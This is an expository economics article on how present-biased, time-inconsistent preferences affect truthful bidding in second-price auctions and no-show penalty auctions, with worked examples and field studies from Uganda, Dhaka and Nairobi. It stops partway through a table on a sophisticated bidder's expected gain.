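# Present bias and dominant-strategy mechanisms: when truthful bidding survives time-inconsistent preferences

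## Dominant strategies, present bias and the bidder as several selves

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for deciding who gets things such as school places, hospital posts or broadcasting licences, and who pays how much. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into an allocation and payments. In an auction, for example, the bids determine the winner and the price. Designers value mechanisms that give each participant a dominant strategy, meaning an action at least as good for her as any other, whatever the other participants do. She then doesn't need to guess their plans.

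Behavioural economists have reasons to doubt that a person's preferences stay the same over time. People book classes and then stay at home, or plan to start saving next month and then put it off for another month. The most common model of this pattern is present bias, an extra weight on the current moment. The proof that an auction has a dominant strategy assumes that the bidder has a single value for the prize, but a person whose preferences shift between bidding, paying and using the prize may not have one.

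### Vickrey's argument

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, bidders submit their bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey made the case for this format in 1961, but *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) notes that sellers of postage stamps had used it as early as 1893. A bidder who values the prize at $40 gets a payoff of $40 minus the price if she wins and zero if she loses.

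| Highest rival bid | She bids $30 | She bids $40 | She bids $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| $35 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| $45 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| $55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other bid does better than $40 in any row. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Raising it to $50 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then she pays more than the prize is worth to her. Lowering it to $30 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $30 and $40, and then she misses a profit.

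The argument does not need a fixed value of $40. Let G(p) be the bidder's gain from winning at price p instead of losing. A bid of b wins at every price below b and at no price above it, so b is best against all rivals if G is positive at prices below b and negative at prices above it. Two conditions secure this. The gain from winning must fall as the price rises, and it must depend on the rivals only through that price. Strictly, G need only cross zero once, from above, but a steadily falling G is a simple way to ensure this. Truthful bidding then means bidding the price at which G is zero, where the bidder is indifferent between winning and losing.

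Suppose that winning is good for a bidder at $10 and $30 but bad at $20. She has no dominant strategy, because a bid of $15 misses the gain at $30, a bid of $35 risks the loss at $20, and which mistake is worse depends on how her rivals bid. She also has none if she cannot tell whether a painting is genuine. A price of $40 is then good if an expert bid it up to that level and bad if a novice did, so her best bid depends on who is bidding and how.

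People can also miss a dominant strategy. Li describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which subjects bid for a virtual prize with a known cash value. The price equaled the second-highest value, the outcome theory predicts, in no more than 20 percent of the second-price auctions. Those subjects miscalculated. Present bias raises a different difficulty, because a biased bidder can calculate perfectly and still disagree next week with her own earlier valuation of the prize.

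### Present bias and preference reversals

The standard formula is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). A person at date t ranks streams of utility u by

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

with β and δ both between 0 and 1. The factor δ is ordinary impatience: each further period of delay shrinks a payoff in the same proportion. The factor β is the present bias. It multiplies everything that does not happen now, once, however far off it is. The u's are utilities at the moment a person feels them, which need not be the moment money changes hands.

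*Doing It Now or Later*, by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, illustrates the effect of β with a person who must do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. With δ = 1 and β = 0.8, she prefers April 1 when asked on February 1, because both dates lie in the future and β reduces the seven hours to 5.6 and the eight to 6.4. When April 1 arrives, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so she puts the work off. Any β below 7/8 gives the same reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin offer the example as an appeal to introspection, not as a measurement.

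With β equal to 1 this cannot happen, whatever δ is. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved more generally that if the weight on a future date depends on its distance from today, a person who keeps reconsidering her plans will stick to them only if that weight shrinks at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. Under any other pattern her preferences are time-inconsistent, and the plan that is best today stops being best when its date comes, even if everything has turned out as she expected.

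### Foreseeing one's own bias

What a biased person does depends heavily on what she thinks she will do later. In *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2020) represent this belief with a perceived bias β̃, the factor she expects to govern her later choices, which lies between β and 1. A sophisticated agent has β̃ = β < 1 and predicts herself correctly. A naive agent has β < 1 but β̃ = 1, so she expects to have no bias from tomorrow on. A partially naive agent has β < β̃ < 1, so she knows she is biased but underestimates how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied partial naivety in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000).

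Two examples in *Doing It Now or Later* show how much the difference matters. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person on four successive Saturdays, and she must miss one of them to write a report. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. Let β = ½ and δ = 1.

A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive agent compares missing 3 today with missing 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and goes to the cinema. She compares 5 with half of 8 on the second Saturday and 8 with half of 13 on the third, and each time the later loss seems smaller. She writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards and sees that she would go to the cinema on the third Saturday, so if she doesn't write on the second, she will miss the film worth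 13. Half of 13 is more than 5, so she will write on the second Saturday. Because she knows this, she can go to the cinema on the first.

Now suppose the task is a pleasure, using a coupon for one of four films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on successive Saturdays. A time-consistent person waits for the 13. The naive agent plans to wait too, but on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to half of 13 and gives in. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so she knows that on the second Saturday waiting would be worth only half of 8 and she would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5, which is less than 3, so she uses the coupon immediately, on the worst film. An agent who correctly predicts that she would give in later may therefore give in sooner.

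O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people show a mixture of sophistication and naivety. People pay for commitment devices, such as Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics, that restrict or penalise their own later choices, and a naive agent would see no use for these. Yet people also repeatedly fail to give up smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow.

### New information and changed preferences

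A person can change her plans without being present-biased. Suppose that on Monday a woman considers an evening class on Thursday. Going requires effort equivalent to a loss of 6 that night and brings her later benefits of 10, so without present bias she goes, for a net gain of 4. But on one Thursday in four her child falls ill, going would mean a loss of 20, and she stays at home. Her Monday self would agree with this decision, since she would have planned to go unless the child was ill. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) states the standard result that if a person updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and her attitude to risk does not change, then the choice that is best for her at a later point is also the one she would have planned for that point.

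If she is not ill and has a β of ½, the class is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2 to her on Monday, so she wants to go. On Thursday it is worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so she stays in, although she has learned nothing new since Monday.

Offering each woman a contract on Monday that forces her to attend can separate the two. The consistent woman with the sometimes sick child turns it down, because it would cut her expected gain from 3 to 0.5. The biased woman will pay for it if she is sophisticated, but sees no point in it if she is naive. A woman who is biased and also has a sometimes sick child gets only 0.25 from the contract, judged on Monday. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they cannot be sure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so also pay to keep options open.

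A designer who believes that people change their minds only because they learn things can stay close to the classical theory by using a dynamic pivot mechanism. In each period, participants report what they have newly learned about their values, and each pays what her presence costs the others. Truth-telling is then a best reply in every period as long as the others also tell the truth, but it is not a dominant strategy. A participant's payments align her gain with the whole group's gain only if the others' later reports are honest. If others will later lie in ways that depend on her report today, she may do better by lying now. So when information arrives over time, part of the guarantee is lost even if no one has a present bias.

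A designer who thinks that preferences themselves shift has to specify how people expect to behave later. She can model them as naive planners, who at each date pick the best plan by that date's preferences and assume they will carry it out. Strotz drew the result as a chain of arcs, in which the person follows the beginning of one plan, then the beginning of the next, and her actual consumption matches none of them. He called such a person a spendthrift.

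She can instead model a sophisticated planner. Strotz gave this person two strategies. One is to precommit, as he did by taking his university salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. The other, for when no binding arrangement is available, is consistent planning, his term for choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The sophisticated agent with the report and the films is a consistent planner. To find her choice, we start at the last date, work out what she will do then, and move back one date at a time, as we would to solve a game between different players who move in turn. This is why the person at one date, with that date's preferences, is called a self. Strotz described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared her to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate, knowing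 that he will die within the year and that the next brother has other favourites.

### The objection that a person is not several players

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, object that talk of multiple selves gives up what economics has always assumed, "the individual as the unit of agency". They make the objection more specific in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), where they point out that Strotz's model starts from a rule about what people expect of themselves, and that nobody can test such a rule directly. They add that if each self counts as a person, statements about welfare become ambiguous.

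Their example is a saver who chooses an illiquid asset over a liquid one that she could spend early. Two readings fit everything she does. On the several-selves reading, the choice helps the self who makes it and hurts the next self, who would have liked to spend, and it is unclear whether the saver is better off. On the reading that Gul and Pesendorfer prefer, she has one unchanging ranking. She most prefers low spending with the money out of reach, then high spending, and last low spending with the money at hand, because resisting the temptation to spend early is so unpleasant. On this reading, locking the money away makes her better off at every date.

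The point about expectations can be answered by dropping the selves and keeping the predictions. Siniscalchi defines sophistication by choices among decision problems, all made at one date. His examples are bets with unknown odds, but the idea also applies to the evening class. Suppose that on Monday the woman is offered three arrangements: she must go, she must stay at home, or she may decide on Thursday. If she strictly prefers having to go over having to stay, and is indifferent between having to stay and being free to decide, she has shown that she expects to stay at home if left free. If she does stay at home on Thursday, she is sophisticated. This definition uses no inner players or unobservable beliefs. Siniscalchi proves that conditions of this sort fully characterise consistent planning. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves derive Strotz's model from axioms about choices at a single date,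 so the two sides' positions are similar on this point.

Naivete can also be seen in behaviour. The economist Freeman shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish later, and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even when neither of them uses it. In the film example, suppose the agent has only two Saturdays on which to write the report, with films worth 5 and 13. If she is naive, she writes at once, since 5 is less than half of 13. If the Saturday with the film worth 8 is added between them, she postpones, because half of 8 is only 4. She then postpones again and writes on the last day. With the coupon, the extra Saturday makes the sophisticated agent act earlier. Facing only 5 and 13, she waits for the 13. With the 8 in between, she knows she would give in to it, so she takes the 5 now.

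The welfare point is harder to answer. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences with a cost of self-control can reproduce any finite set of choices that Strotz's theory allows, so no amount of data on bids or savings can show which reading is right. There is also a technical argument for the temptation reading, because Strotz's version runs into known difficulties over infinite horizons. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) builds costly self-control into its model of naive people for this reason. The choice of reading matters little for predicting what a present-biased person will bid, but it matters a good deal for judging whether an auction served her well.

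### Which self, and which outcome

Economists who work with present bias mostly settle the welfare question by convention. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a date 0 at which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later dates equally, and they judge her conduct from there. Her long-run welfare is then the sum of her payoffs without β. By this measure, foresight leaves the sophisticated agent 8 better off than the naive agent in the report example, where she misses a 5 instead of a 13, and 5 worse off in the coupon example. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that such comparisons are "in principle problematic", since the selves disagree. The cautious alternative is to call one outcome better only if every self agrees, but then a single dissenting self is enough to leave two outcomes unranked. Strotz similarly trusted a person to divide her means among future dates, provided that none of those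 dates was close.

A dominant strategy is an action at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. If the bidder is several players, one could count her later selves among those participants, but then almost nothing would be dominant when the prize needs later effort. A place in the Thursday class is worth 2 to Monday's self if Thursday's self attends and nothing if she does not, and no single bid suits both cases. So the definition has to hold the bidder's later conduct fixed and vary only the rivals' actions. The natural way to do this is to use her own forecast of that conduct. G(p) then becomes a difference in subjective expected utility, what she expects to gain given what she believes she will do later, and β̃ supplies the belief. The gain as the bidding self sees it must fall with the price and depend on the rivals only through the price.

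That determines whether she has a best bid by her own judgment on the day she bids. One can also compute G from what she will actually do, by replacing β̃ with β, or from her long-run welfare, by also removing the β that scales her payoffs. A sophisticated agent correctly forecasts what she will do, though her Monday self may still value the result differently from her Thursday self or from the long-run view. A naive agent expects on Monday to gain 2 from the class, but on Thursday she stays at home and gains nothing. A bid of 2 can therefore be her dominant strategy by her own forecast and still lose her money whenever she wins at a price above zero.

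## The sealed-bid second-price auction when payment and use come at different dates

Because β reduces later payoffs but not immediate ones, a present-biased bidder's bid depends on when she uses the prize and when she pays for it. Her truthful bid is the price at which her gain from winning, G(p), is zero. Changing the dates of use and payment usually changes that price, but bidding it remains a dominant strategy because G still falls as the price rises and depends on her rivals only through the price.

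### One prize on three schedules

In a constructed example, winning brings a benefit of 100, the bidder has β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and she makes no decisions after the auction. On the day she pays, her loss equals the price.

| Schedule | Gain from winning at price p | Truthful bid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now, benefit later | 60 − p | 60 |
| Pay later, benefit later | 60 − 0.6p | 100 |
| Pay later, benefit now | 100 − 0.6p | about 167 |

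If she pays today for a benefit next month, β reduces the benefit but not the price, so she bids 60. If both come later, β reduces both by the same proportion, so she cares less about the whole transaction but still bids 100. If she enjoys the prize today and pays next month, as with a concert ticket charged to a credit card, β reduces only the price, and she bids about 167.

More generally, let D(t) be the weight she gives to something t periods away, so that D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδᵗ for later dates. A benefit of v at date s and a payment at date t give

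G(p) = D(s)v − D(t)p,

and the truthful bid is v × D(s)/D(t). The slope of G is −D(t), which is negative as long as she gives the payment any weight at all. Instalments fit the same formula. If a quarter of the price is due today and the rest later, a price of p costs her 0.25p + 0.6 × 0.75p = 0.7p, and for a later benefit of 100 she bids 60/0.7, or about 86.

Tonight, the bidder's dominant strategy is to bid 167 for a concert worth 100 to her. If the highest rival bid is 120, winning is worth 100 − 0.6 × 120 = 28 to her, and a bid of 100 would lose. Next month, when the concert is over and she has to pay 120, she will wish she had bid 100. The day before, when the concert and the payment both lay in the future, her dominant strategy was also to bid 100. The bid the auctioneer receives therefore depends on when he collects bids.

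The perceived bias β̃ does not affect the bid. The bidder makes her only decision on the day of the auction, so she has no later choices to predict, and a naive agent bids the same amount as a sophisticated agent with the same β. Foreseeing her bias would help her only if she could act on it earlier, for example by leaving a binding bid with the auctioneer the day before.

### The payment date can decide who wins

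When bidders know their own values and have time-consistent preferences, truthful bidding in a second-price auction gives the prize to the person who values it most. With present bias, the prize can go to someone else. Suppose Ana's long-run value for the prize, before applying β, is 100 and Ben's is 80. Ana has β = 0.6, Ben has β = 0.9, and both have δ = 1.

| Schedule | Ana bids | Ben bids | Result | Winner's long-run gain |
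|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now, benefit later | 60 | 72 | Ben wins at 60 | 20 |
| Pay later, benefit later | 100 | 80 | Ana wins at 80 | 20 |
| Pay later, benefit now | 167 | 89 | Ana wins at 89 | 11 |

Both bid truthfully on every schedule. But with immediate payment, Ben wins because their biases differ, even though he gets 20 less from the prize than Ana would. If both had β = 0.6, immediate payment would reduce their bids in the same proportion, to 60 for Ana and 48 for Ben, and Ana would win. Ben outbids Ana when the ratio of her β to his is less than the ratio of his value to hers, and here 0.67 is less than 0.8.

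Immediate enjoyment can cause a worse error. If Ana valued the prize at only 70, she would bid about 117 when she could enjoy it at once and pay later. She would beat Ben and pay 89, a long-run loss of 19. An auctioneer who wants the bidder with the highest long-run value to win should therefore take binding bids before either the payment or the benefit occurs. With δ = 1, β then does not affect any bid.

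Ordinary impatience can produce some of the same bids. A bidder with no present bias but a δ of 0.6 per month also bids 60 if she pays today for a benefit of 100 next month. To tell the two apart, an auctioneer can move both dates a month later. The impatient bidder still bids 60, because one month still separates payment from benefit, while the biased bidder now bids 100. The long-run criterion drops β but, as Sarver notes, keeps δ, so a bid of 60 equals the prize's value to the impatient bidder but is 40 too low for the biased one.

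Impatience can still lead to inefficient results when bidders' preferences are time-consistent. Nikutta's *Three Essays in the Theory of Auctions* (2003) studies a sequence of second-price auctions for similar objects. All bidders value the first object equally, and each bidder's value declines from one auction to the next at a rate that only he knows. The most impatient bidders should be served early. But if there are more bidders than objects, a very impatient bidder who misses the first one should get nothing, because a late object is almost worthless to him. Nikutta shows that there may be no single rule for turning patience into bids that achieves both aims. The inefficiency arises because the objects are sold one after another to people with different and private rates of impatience.

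### Payment dates in real purchases

Field experiments have found that people bid more when they can pay later. Beltramo, Levine and Blalock (2014), in *The Effect of Marketing Messages, Liquidity Constraints, and Household Bargaining*, ran second-price auctions for a fuel-saving wood stove in 36 parishes in rural Uganda. Participants at each meeting bid twice, once for payment within a week and once for payment in four equal weekly instalments. The average bid was 41 percent higher with instalments, at $6.83 compared with $4.86, and the average price that winners faced rose from $12.87 to $16.78.

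Present bias could cause a gap like this. Beltramo and colleagues include β in their model and note that it lowers what people will pay up front but also shrinks the burden of later payments. But the terms of sale make β a weak explanation. Winners on both plans had to leave a deposit of at least about a quarter of the price on the day of the auction, with the rest due later. If the "present" is a single day, β has the same effect under both plans, and the bidder in the constructed example would offer 86 under either. β could explain the gap only if the present lasted about a week, so that the bidder felt the whole price at once under one plan and only part of it under the other.

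Lack of cash is a simpler explanation. A household that can neither save nor borrow has to take the whole price out of one week's spending, and each further dollar hurts more than the last. In the published version of the study, *The effect of marketing messages and payment over time*, Beltramo, Blalock and colleagues (2015) describe the increase as consistent with financial constraints. A household short of cash still has a dominant strategy, because a higher price is always worse for it.

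The Ugandan bids are also an imperfect record of what people would pay. From the bids, Beltramo and colleagues predicted that 4 percent of people would buy a stove at a fixed price of $12, but 35 percent of 63 participants bought one at two sales meetings in neighbouring villages. At $16, the prediction was 2.25 percent, but 5 percent of 349 participants bought one. The comparison is rough because the meetings took place some months apart and in slightly less remote places. Some auction participants who were sure they would lose also reportedly bid zero. This doesn't contradict the theory, since a person who is certain to lose gives up nothing by bidding too low.

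Guiteras, Levine and colleagues (2013), in *Credit Constraints, Present Bias and Investment in Health*, tried to separate impatience from lack of credit. They offered a ceramic water filter to 400 households in the slums of Dhaka, Bangladesh. Each household named the most it would pay, a random draw then set the price, and the household bought the filter at that price if it was no higher than its bid. The random price plays the same role as the highest rival bid, so truthful bidding is dominant for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction. The median bid was $9.30 for immediate payment, $17 with a six-month loan and $20 with a loan of up to twelve months.

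The households also bid on layaway plans, which had the same payment schedule as the loans but delivered the filter only at the end. Nearly all of them bid the same amount either way. If people discounted everything at one rate, waiting for the filter should have lowered their bids, so Guiteras and colleagues inferred that lack of credit mattered more than impatience. They also considered that people might discount money heavily without discounting the health benefits of a filter. Using a model based on that assumption, they estimated that the median household discounted its other spending by 17 percent a month.

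The layaway comparison is better at detecting ordinary impatience than present bias. Suppose a filter gives equal benefits in each of twelve months. A household with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 values it at 1 + 11 × 0.6 = 7.6 months of benefit if it arrives now, and at 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 if it arrives in two months. Bids in round numbers could easily hide this difference of about 5 percent. An ordinary discount rate of 17 percent a month on the filter's benefits would cut its value by more than a quarter over the same delay.

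Guiteras and colleagues point out that if people could borrow freely, even present-biased bidders would be indifferent between payment dates with the same present value, because they could use an outside loan to move the cost to any date. Ana bids 60 under immediate payment only if she can't do this. If she could borrow at no interest, she would bid 100, because she could pay the auctioneer today with a loan and repay it next month.

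People may also bid more when they pay later because they overlook the payment. Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, used the same random-price method with about 1,000 households in Nairobi. The charcoal stove they offered cost $40 in shops and saved $237 in fuel over two years. A three-month loan raised the average amount households would pay from $12 to $25. When the interviewer reminded households of the coming loan payments as they named their price, the effect of the loan fell by $4. Inattention enters G in the same way as β, by reducing the weight on a later price. A reminder changes an inattentive bidder's truthful bid but not a present-biased bidder's, because the present-biased bidder has already counted the payment and given it less weight.

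The payment date affected bids in all three experiments, but none isolates β. Laboratory designs such as the "patience auctions" of Olivola and Wang (2015), in which people bid for delayed rewards, measure discounting more directly.

### A prize that needs a later decision

Many prizes have value only if the winner takes some further action. Ma and colleagues analyse a single scarce resource that the winner must turn up to use. Suppose two people bid on Monday for the last place in a Friday exercise class. The winner owes the price on Friday whether or not she attends.

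| | Effort on Friday | Later benefit | Chance of being able to attend | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

We work backwards from Friday, with δ = 1. If person 1 can go on Friday, the class is worth −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2 to her then, so she stays at home. For person 2 it is worth −6 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she goes if she can. On Monday, effort, benefit and price are all in the future, so β multiplies each of them and cancels. Each person therefore bids the expected long-run value of the place, given what she thinks she will do with it.

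Ma and colleagues work out the case in which both people are sophisticated. Person 1 knows she will never go, so the place is worth nothing to her and she bids 0. Person 2 expects to go half the time and gain 4 when she does, so she bids 2. Person 2 wins and pays nothing. The expected value of the place is then 2, but it would be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 if person 1 had it and went whenever she could. Person 1 cannot get that value by bidding more, because paying for the place would not get her to the class.

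In a constructed variant of the example, person 1 is naive. On Monday she expects to weigh Friday's effort against the full benefit of 16 and to go whenever she can. She therefore bids 4.8 and wins at a price of 2. On Friday she stays at home, so she ends the week with a payoff of −2. Person 2, who would have used the place half the time, doesn't get it.

Person 1's bid of 4.8 is nevertheless a dominant strategy by her own forecast. On Friday she compares −p − 10 + 0.5 × 16 from going with −p from staying. The price is on both sides, so it affects neither her choice nor her forecast of it on Monday. The place is therefore worth a fixed amount to her on Monday, 4.8 if she is naive and 0 if she is sophisticated. Her gain from winning falls steadily as the price rises, and her rival's bid matters only because it sets that price. Naivete makes her value for the place wrong, but it doesn't affect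 the argument for bidding that value.

| Price | Gain naive person 1 expects | Gain she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −4 |
| 6 | −1.2 | −6 |

Her bid of 4.8 wins at every price where the middle column is positive and loses at every price where it is negative. But she never goes, so her best bid would be 0, as the last column shows. Ma and colleagues' definition of voluntary participation also relies on the bidder's own forecast. It requires that nobody expect to lose by taking part, but it allows her to end up worse off.

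Between these extremes, person 1 expects to go if her perceived bias β̃ is at least 10/16, or 0.625. She bids 0 if β̃ is 0.6 and 4.8 if it is 0.65, although in both cases her real β is 0.5 and she will stay at home. The bid jumps because the effort is always 10. If the effort varies, the bid changes gradually with β̃. Suppose the effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and the later benefit is 8. By the formula Ma and colleagues derive for this case, a naive agent bids 1.6 and a sophisticated agent with β = 0.5 bids 1.2. The place is also worth 1.2 to a naive agent with the same β, so she loses on average only when the price is between 1.2 and 1.6.

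Ma and colleagues prove that a bid never falls as β̃ rises. A person who believes she is less biased expects to attend on additional days, when the effort is higher than she would otherwise have accepted. She expects to attend on those days only if the effort is less than β̃ times the benefit, and therefore less than the full benefit. So each additional day can only add to what she thinks the place is worth.

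The payment date also matters. If the gym charges the winner on Monday, when the bidding takes place, β reduces the value of the place but not the price. Naive person 1 bids 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4, person 2 bids 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and sophisticated person 1 still bids 0. So β̃ determines what a bidder expects to do with the place, and her actual β on Monday determines how much she will pay that day for the value she expects.

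In one set of simulations by Ma and colleagues, 30 people with evenly spaced values of β competed for five places, and each winner paid the sixth-highest bid. When everyone was naive, bids did not depend on β, so the most biased people won places as often as the least biased but gained much less from them. When everyone was sophisticated, the most biased people bid so little that they effectively never attended and gained nothing. In other simulations, with random biases, places went unused less often and produced more value when bidders were sophisticated than when they were naive, mainly because the most biased people bid too little to win.

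### When the price does affect the later choice

This reasoning depends on the winner owing the price whatever she does later, and sellers cannot always enforce that. In Uganda, 28 winning bidders refused to pay. Among buyers who had agreed to pay within a week, 8.5 percent returned the stove and another 4.3 percent defaulted. Among those paying in instalments, 15.6 percent returned it and another 8.9 percent defaulted. Beltramo and colleagues did not establish why, and poor households have many reasons to miss a payment. Present bias would be one, since on the day a payment is due, a present-biased buyer counts the money in full but multiplies the stove's remaining benefits by β.

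Suppose a bidder with β = 0.6 bids today, owes the price next month and receives a benefit of 100 the month after. If she refuses to pay, she gives up the prize and owes a fee of 10. When payment is due, the benefit is worth 60 to her, so she pays if the price is at most 70 and otherwise takes the fee. A sophisticated bidder foresees this and bids 70. Today she wants to win at any price up to 70, because she will pay it and gain in the long run, but at a higher price she would only owe the fee. A naive bidder expects to pay and bids 100. If the highest rival bid is 80, she wins, refuses to pay next month and loses 10.

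Both bidders still have a dominant strategy, because each expects to gain from winning at low prices and to lose at high ones. But β̃ now affects the bid even though the prize requires no effort, because the bidder decides later whether to pay.

The price can also affect whether a winner attends when she has no way to avoid paying it. Suppose person 1 is sophisticated and hates to waste money, and will make herself go to the class on Friday only if she has paid at least 3 for it. If person 2 bids 2, person 1 is better off losing, because if she won she would pay 2 and stay at home. If person 2 bids 4, person 1 is better off winning, because she would go whenever she could and gain 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 on average. No bid loses to 2 and beats 4, so she has no dominant strategy. If she were naive, she would expect to go at any price, and bidding 4.8 would still be her dominant strategy.

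## Bidding on no-show penalties: a mechanism that present bias breaks

The winner of a second-price auction owes the price whether or not she uses the prize, so the price gives her no reason to turn up. An organiser who cares about attendance can instead charge winners who don't turn up. Ma, Meir and colleagues (2018), in *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, proposed an auction in which people bid the largest no-show penalty they would accept. An unbiased person has a dominant strategy in this auction, but Ma and colleagues (2020) showed that a present-biased person who knows her bias may not have one.

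### Reserved places that nobody uses

The co-founder of Turnstyle, a Boston fitness company, counted 40 to 50 no-shows and late cancellations a day at its first cycling studio, or more than 15,000 a year. Ma and colleagues quote him alongside organisers of free events, who report no-show rates of up to 50 percent. The rate can be 20 percent even when people have paid in advance. For outpatient clinics, The DO's *Model reduces no shows increases patient visits* (2018) reports no-show rates of 23.1 to 33.6 percent and puts the cost at 14 percent of expected daily revenue. The systematic review *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings* found a lower median of 14.2 percent, with rates ranging from 5.2 to 38.0 percent.

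Present bias explains only some of these absences. In a 2015 patient survey that The DO describes, the main reasons were forgetting the appointment, being called in to work and failing to reach anyone at the clinic to cancel. A penalty might help patients remember their appointments, but it can't stop them from being called in to work.

Many organisers already charge people who don't show up. Turnstyle introduced a $20 penalty, and one company offering students a site visit set a $15 no-show fee. The amount is hard to choose, because a penalty that is too small won't change behaviour and one that is too large will drive people away. Ma and colleagues let the bidders set the penalty.

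### How the penalty auction works

On Monday, each person bids the largest penalty she would accept for not using a place on Friday. The highest bidders get the places, and the highest losing bid becomes the penalty, which is the second-highest bid when there is one place. A winner pays the penalty only if she doesn't turn up. Ma and colleagues call this the contingent second-price mechanism, because the payment depends on what the winner does. In an ordinary auction on Friday, people would know whether they could come, but they couldn't plan their week around the result.

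Let V be an unbiased person's value for using the place, after subtracting the effort. She learns V on Friday, and it is negative if she would rather be elsewhere. Facing a penalty z, she goes if V is at least −z and otherwise pays. Her expected gain from winning is

u(z) = E[max(V, −z)].

Take again a later benefit of 8 and an effort equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20.

| Penalty | She goes if the effort is at most | Chance that she goes | Expected gain |
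|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 40% | 1.600 |
| 1 | 9 | 45% | 1.025 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 11 | 55% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 12 | 60% | −0.400 |

Ma and colleagues prove that the expected gain is always continuous, convex and falling in the penalty. It falls because a higher penalty lowers one of the two numbers in the formula and leaves the other unchanged. It is convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly, because she pays the penalty only when she stays away, and she stays away less often as the penalty grows. The slope at any point is minus the probability that she stays away. In the table, the gain falls by 0.575 over the first unit of penalty and by only 0.425 over the fourth.

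The argument also assumes that she would lose on average if she had to go every time, whatever the effort. Otherwise she would accept any penalty, since she could always avoid it by going. With this assumption, her gain starts above zero, crosses zero once as the penalty rises, and then stays below it. The person in the table breaks even at a penalty of about 3.06, and bidding that amount is her dominant strategy for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction.

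### What the auction optimises

A penalty bid carries information about reliability that an ordinary bid does not. Suppose a busy person would gain 30 from a class but has a 10 percent chance of being free, while a regular would gain 3 and has a 90 percent chance. In a second-price auction, the busy person bids 30 × 0.1 = 3 and beats the regular, who bids 2.7. If they bid on penalties instead, the busy person can accept a penalty of at most 3/0.9, or about 3.3, because she expects to pay it nine times in ten. The regular can accept up to 2.7/0.1 = 27. The regular wins, and the chance that someone uses the place rises from 10 to 90 percent.

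Ma and colleagues compare their auction with other mechanisms that have a dominant strategy, treat bidders alike and use chance only to break ties. These mechanisms must also pay nothing to losers, never run at a loss on average and leave nobody worse off in expectation for taking part. Leaving ties aside, they prove that no such mechanism gets at least as much use out of the place as their auction does for every group of bidders, and more for some. If the organiser always hands out the place and everyone agrees on which of any two possible charges is worse, the penalty auction gets the most use out of the place for every group. It is also the only mechanism in the class that always hands out the place and never charges a winner who uses it.

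More use is not always better. At a penalty of 3, the person in the table goes on days when the effort is 11 and the benefit is 8, purely to avoid paying. Her attendance is worthwhile overall only if other people gain at least 3 from it, for example because a full class is livelier. Ma and colleagues therefore study a version that caps the penalty at the value of attendance to others. People willing to accept a penalty at the cap also bid an up-front payment. This version is an ordinary second-price auction if the cap is zero and the penalty auction if there is no cap. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism of the kind described above produces at least as much total value as this version for every group and more for some.

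These optimality results are for a single place. With several different places, such as classes at different hours, people still have a dominant strategy if the organiser asks for full information about their values and sets the lowest penalties at which no two people want the same place. The auction is then no longer guaranteed to achieve higher use than a standard auction, although it did so on average in simulations with three places and two to fifteen people.

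This argument assumes that the self who decides on Friday wants what the self who bid on Monday wanted. A lower penalty then cannot hurt the bidder, because anything an unbiased person would do under a penalty of 5, she could also do under a penalty of 4, and pay less if she doesn't show up. In 2018, Ma and colleagues left bidders who violate this assumption to future work.

### A sophisticated bidder without a best bid

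Person 1 from the class example faces an effort of 10 for a later benefit of 16, can attend with probability 0.8 and has β = 0.5. If she is sophisticated, she knows that going will be worth −2 to her on Friday. If she stays home, she pays the penalty the same day, so she counts it in full. She will go only if the penalty is at least 2.

| Penalty | Does she go when she can? | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
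| 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | No | −1 |
| 1.9 | No | −1.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.4 |
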